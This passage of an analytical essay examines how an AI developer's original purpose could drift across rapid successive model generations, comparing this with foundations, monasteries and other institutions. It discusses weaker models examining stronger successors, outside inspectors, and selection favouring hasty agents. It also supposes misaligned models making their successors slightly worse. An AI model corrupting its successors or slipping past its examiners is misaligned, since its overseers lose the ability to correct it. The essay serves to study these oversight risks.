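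In the same discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, Jess Riedel pointed out that the paper was mostly about technological feasibility. Dai replied that if the only workable method sacrificed 99% of the future's potential value, that loss would matter more than feasibility.

Today's developers could probably protect themselves best by varying the examiners, using models from another company and keeping people involved. Most models are trained on much of the same text, so they may still share some flaws, and nobody knows how many.

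### Faster handoffs and stronger successors

A developer that trains a new model every two months goes through sixty handoffs in ten years, while a foundation that changes its president once a decade takes six centuries. If each handoff carries an independent 1% chance of a lasting change, the original purpose has about a 55% chance of surviving all sixty. Inspectors also have less time between handoffs. METR's inquiry at Anthropic lasted longer than the gaps between the training runs it listed, though those models may not have been successive generations.

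One large advantage of fast succession is that the founders are still there. The people who write a model's constitution could examine dozens of generations and correct the training when they find a fault. They can also start each generation from the original text and an untouched base model, which mostly prevented traits from growing in Roe's experiments. Fast succession is therefore most dangerous when each generation builds on the last and nobody has time to check the result.

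A successor may also be too capable for its examiners to judge. A Japanese merchant who watched an adopted heir for twenty years could at least understand the heir's accounts. An older model may be unable to work out a much more capable model's intentions or predict the results of its actions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that a dominant institution might therefore have to prohibit any AI better than its own, but this would not work for a company whose business is building better AI.

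The best evidence that a weaker model can correct a stronger one is Sonnet 5's repair of an early Opus 4.8, but the gap between those models was small and people had already identified the faults. A weaker examiner can partly compensate with more time, more copies and access to the stronger model's internal state, though nobody has shown that this works across a large gap. The examiner and successor could also share a weakness. Dai's later interview, Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, considers whether AI systems' philosophical and strategic competence will lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science.

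### Who is left to object

Newcomers have sometimes corrected the organizations they joined. Forethought cites the physicist Max Planck's view that science usually advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. Moral progress may likewise need new minds whose makers have not pushed them too hard towards current opinion. That source of correction could disappear if people design their successors to agree with them. For example, a dictator who had designed his citizens to approve of him would not need to watch them for dissent.

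A new generation with its own values can cause drift or correct it. AI successors that never object will keep whatever purpose their makers gave them, including any mistakes. Drift may then start less often but last longer, because the organization has lost a source of correction.

For now, AI companies face outsiders with some power to object, such as METR and the attorneys general who bargained with OpenAI. A developer could also borrow from monastic visitation by training an examiner on the original constitution without exposing it to later interpretations. The examiner would have only the authority that the developer or the law gave it.

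### Groups that change while their members do not

In a 2024 online discussion, another critic argued that civilization has never had much central control over its values. Cultural and evolutionary pressures could therefore change those values a great deal even if every AI system did what its makers intended.

Suppose a company runs equal numbers of cautious and hasty agents. The hasty ones finish 10% more tasks, and the company copies agents in proportion to the tasks they finish. After twenty rounds of copying, 87% of the agents are hasty, although no agent has changed its values. A test that compared each agent's answers with its earlier ones would find no drift.

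A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asked whether natural selection would also operate among immortal institutions with conflicting values. *AGI and Lock-in* partly answers this by arguing that such pressures matter only while competitors are fairly equal, so a dominant coalition could ignore them. Forethought adds that even equal rivals could each keep what they have if defending territory became much easier than attacking it. Neither condition holds for today's AI companies, which compete for customers and copy whatever sells. The reader's point therefore seems stronger for the next few years than for the distant future that both works mainly discuss.

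### Whether the risk grows or shrinks

The simplest version of the argument from precedent assumes that the risk of drift is the same at every handoff. A Forethought essay gives a reason why it might fall. A government that can secure its power for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. The essay calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Something similar could happen in AI succession if fairly faithful models helped developers to make more faithful ones. If the risk started at 5% and halved at each handoff, the original purpose would have about a 90% chance of surviving however many handoffs there were.

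The risk could also grow with each handoff if misaligned models make their successors slightly worse. If the same 5% risk grows by a tenth each time, the purpose has about a 43% chance of surviving ten handoffs, compared with 60% if the risk stays constant. Favaro and Clark worry about this kind of compounding misalignment. No one has measured whether the risk rises or falls over successive handoffs.

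Forethought's essay covers more than AI companies. It is about path dependence, or events that could have gone otherwise and whose effects might last about as long as civilization. MacAskill estimates that this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-term future could be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. He is not confident about the particular events, such as a global concentration of power, but thinks they are likely enough to matter. On this view, values that never drift can be as dangerous as values that do if the wrong people choose them. Forethought's *Better Futures* lists "explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways to keep options open, and a foundation's planned closing date is an older example of such a commitment.

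### Which mechanisms carry over

| Mechanism in human organizations | Does it carry over to AI succession? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The founder dies and nobody can ask what he meant | No | Developers can store an old model and consult it |
| Followers obey the founder but not his successor | No | A model's obedience comes from training, not devotion to a person |
| The organization bends towards those who support it | Yes | Developers need investors, customers and governments |
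| Interpreters loosen the founding text | Yes | Current models help turn a constitution into training examples |
| Newcomers pull a norm back towards their own judgment | Yes, in small experiments | A planted preference faded over ten generations |
| Staff protect their posts and incomes | Depends on design | Models have no careers, but training can give them other aims |
| Leaders choose successors like themselves | Depends on design | Models favor their own answers, but developers can use other judges |
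| Successors repeat the founder's old answers | Depends on design | Developers could defer too much to a stored original |
| Small errors add up | Depends on design | The risk is greater if each generation builds on the last |
| Members return to the founding text | Depends on design | Some model or person must be free to reject the current interpretation |
| Outsiders inspect or sue | Depends on design and law | Inspectors need access, and someone needs the power to act on what they find |
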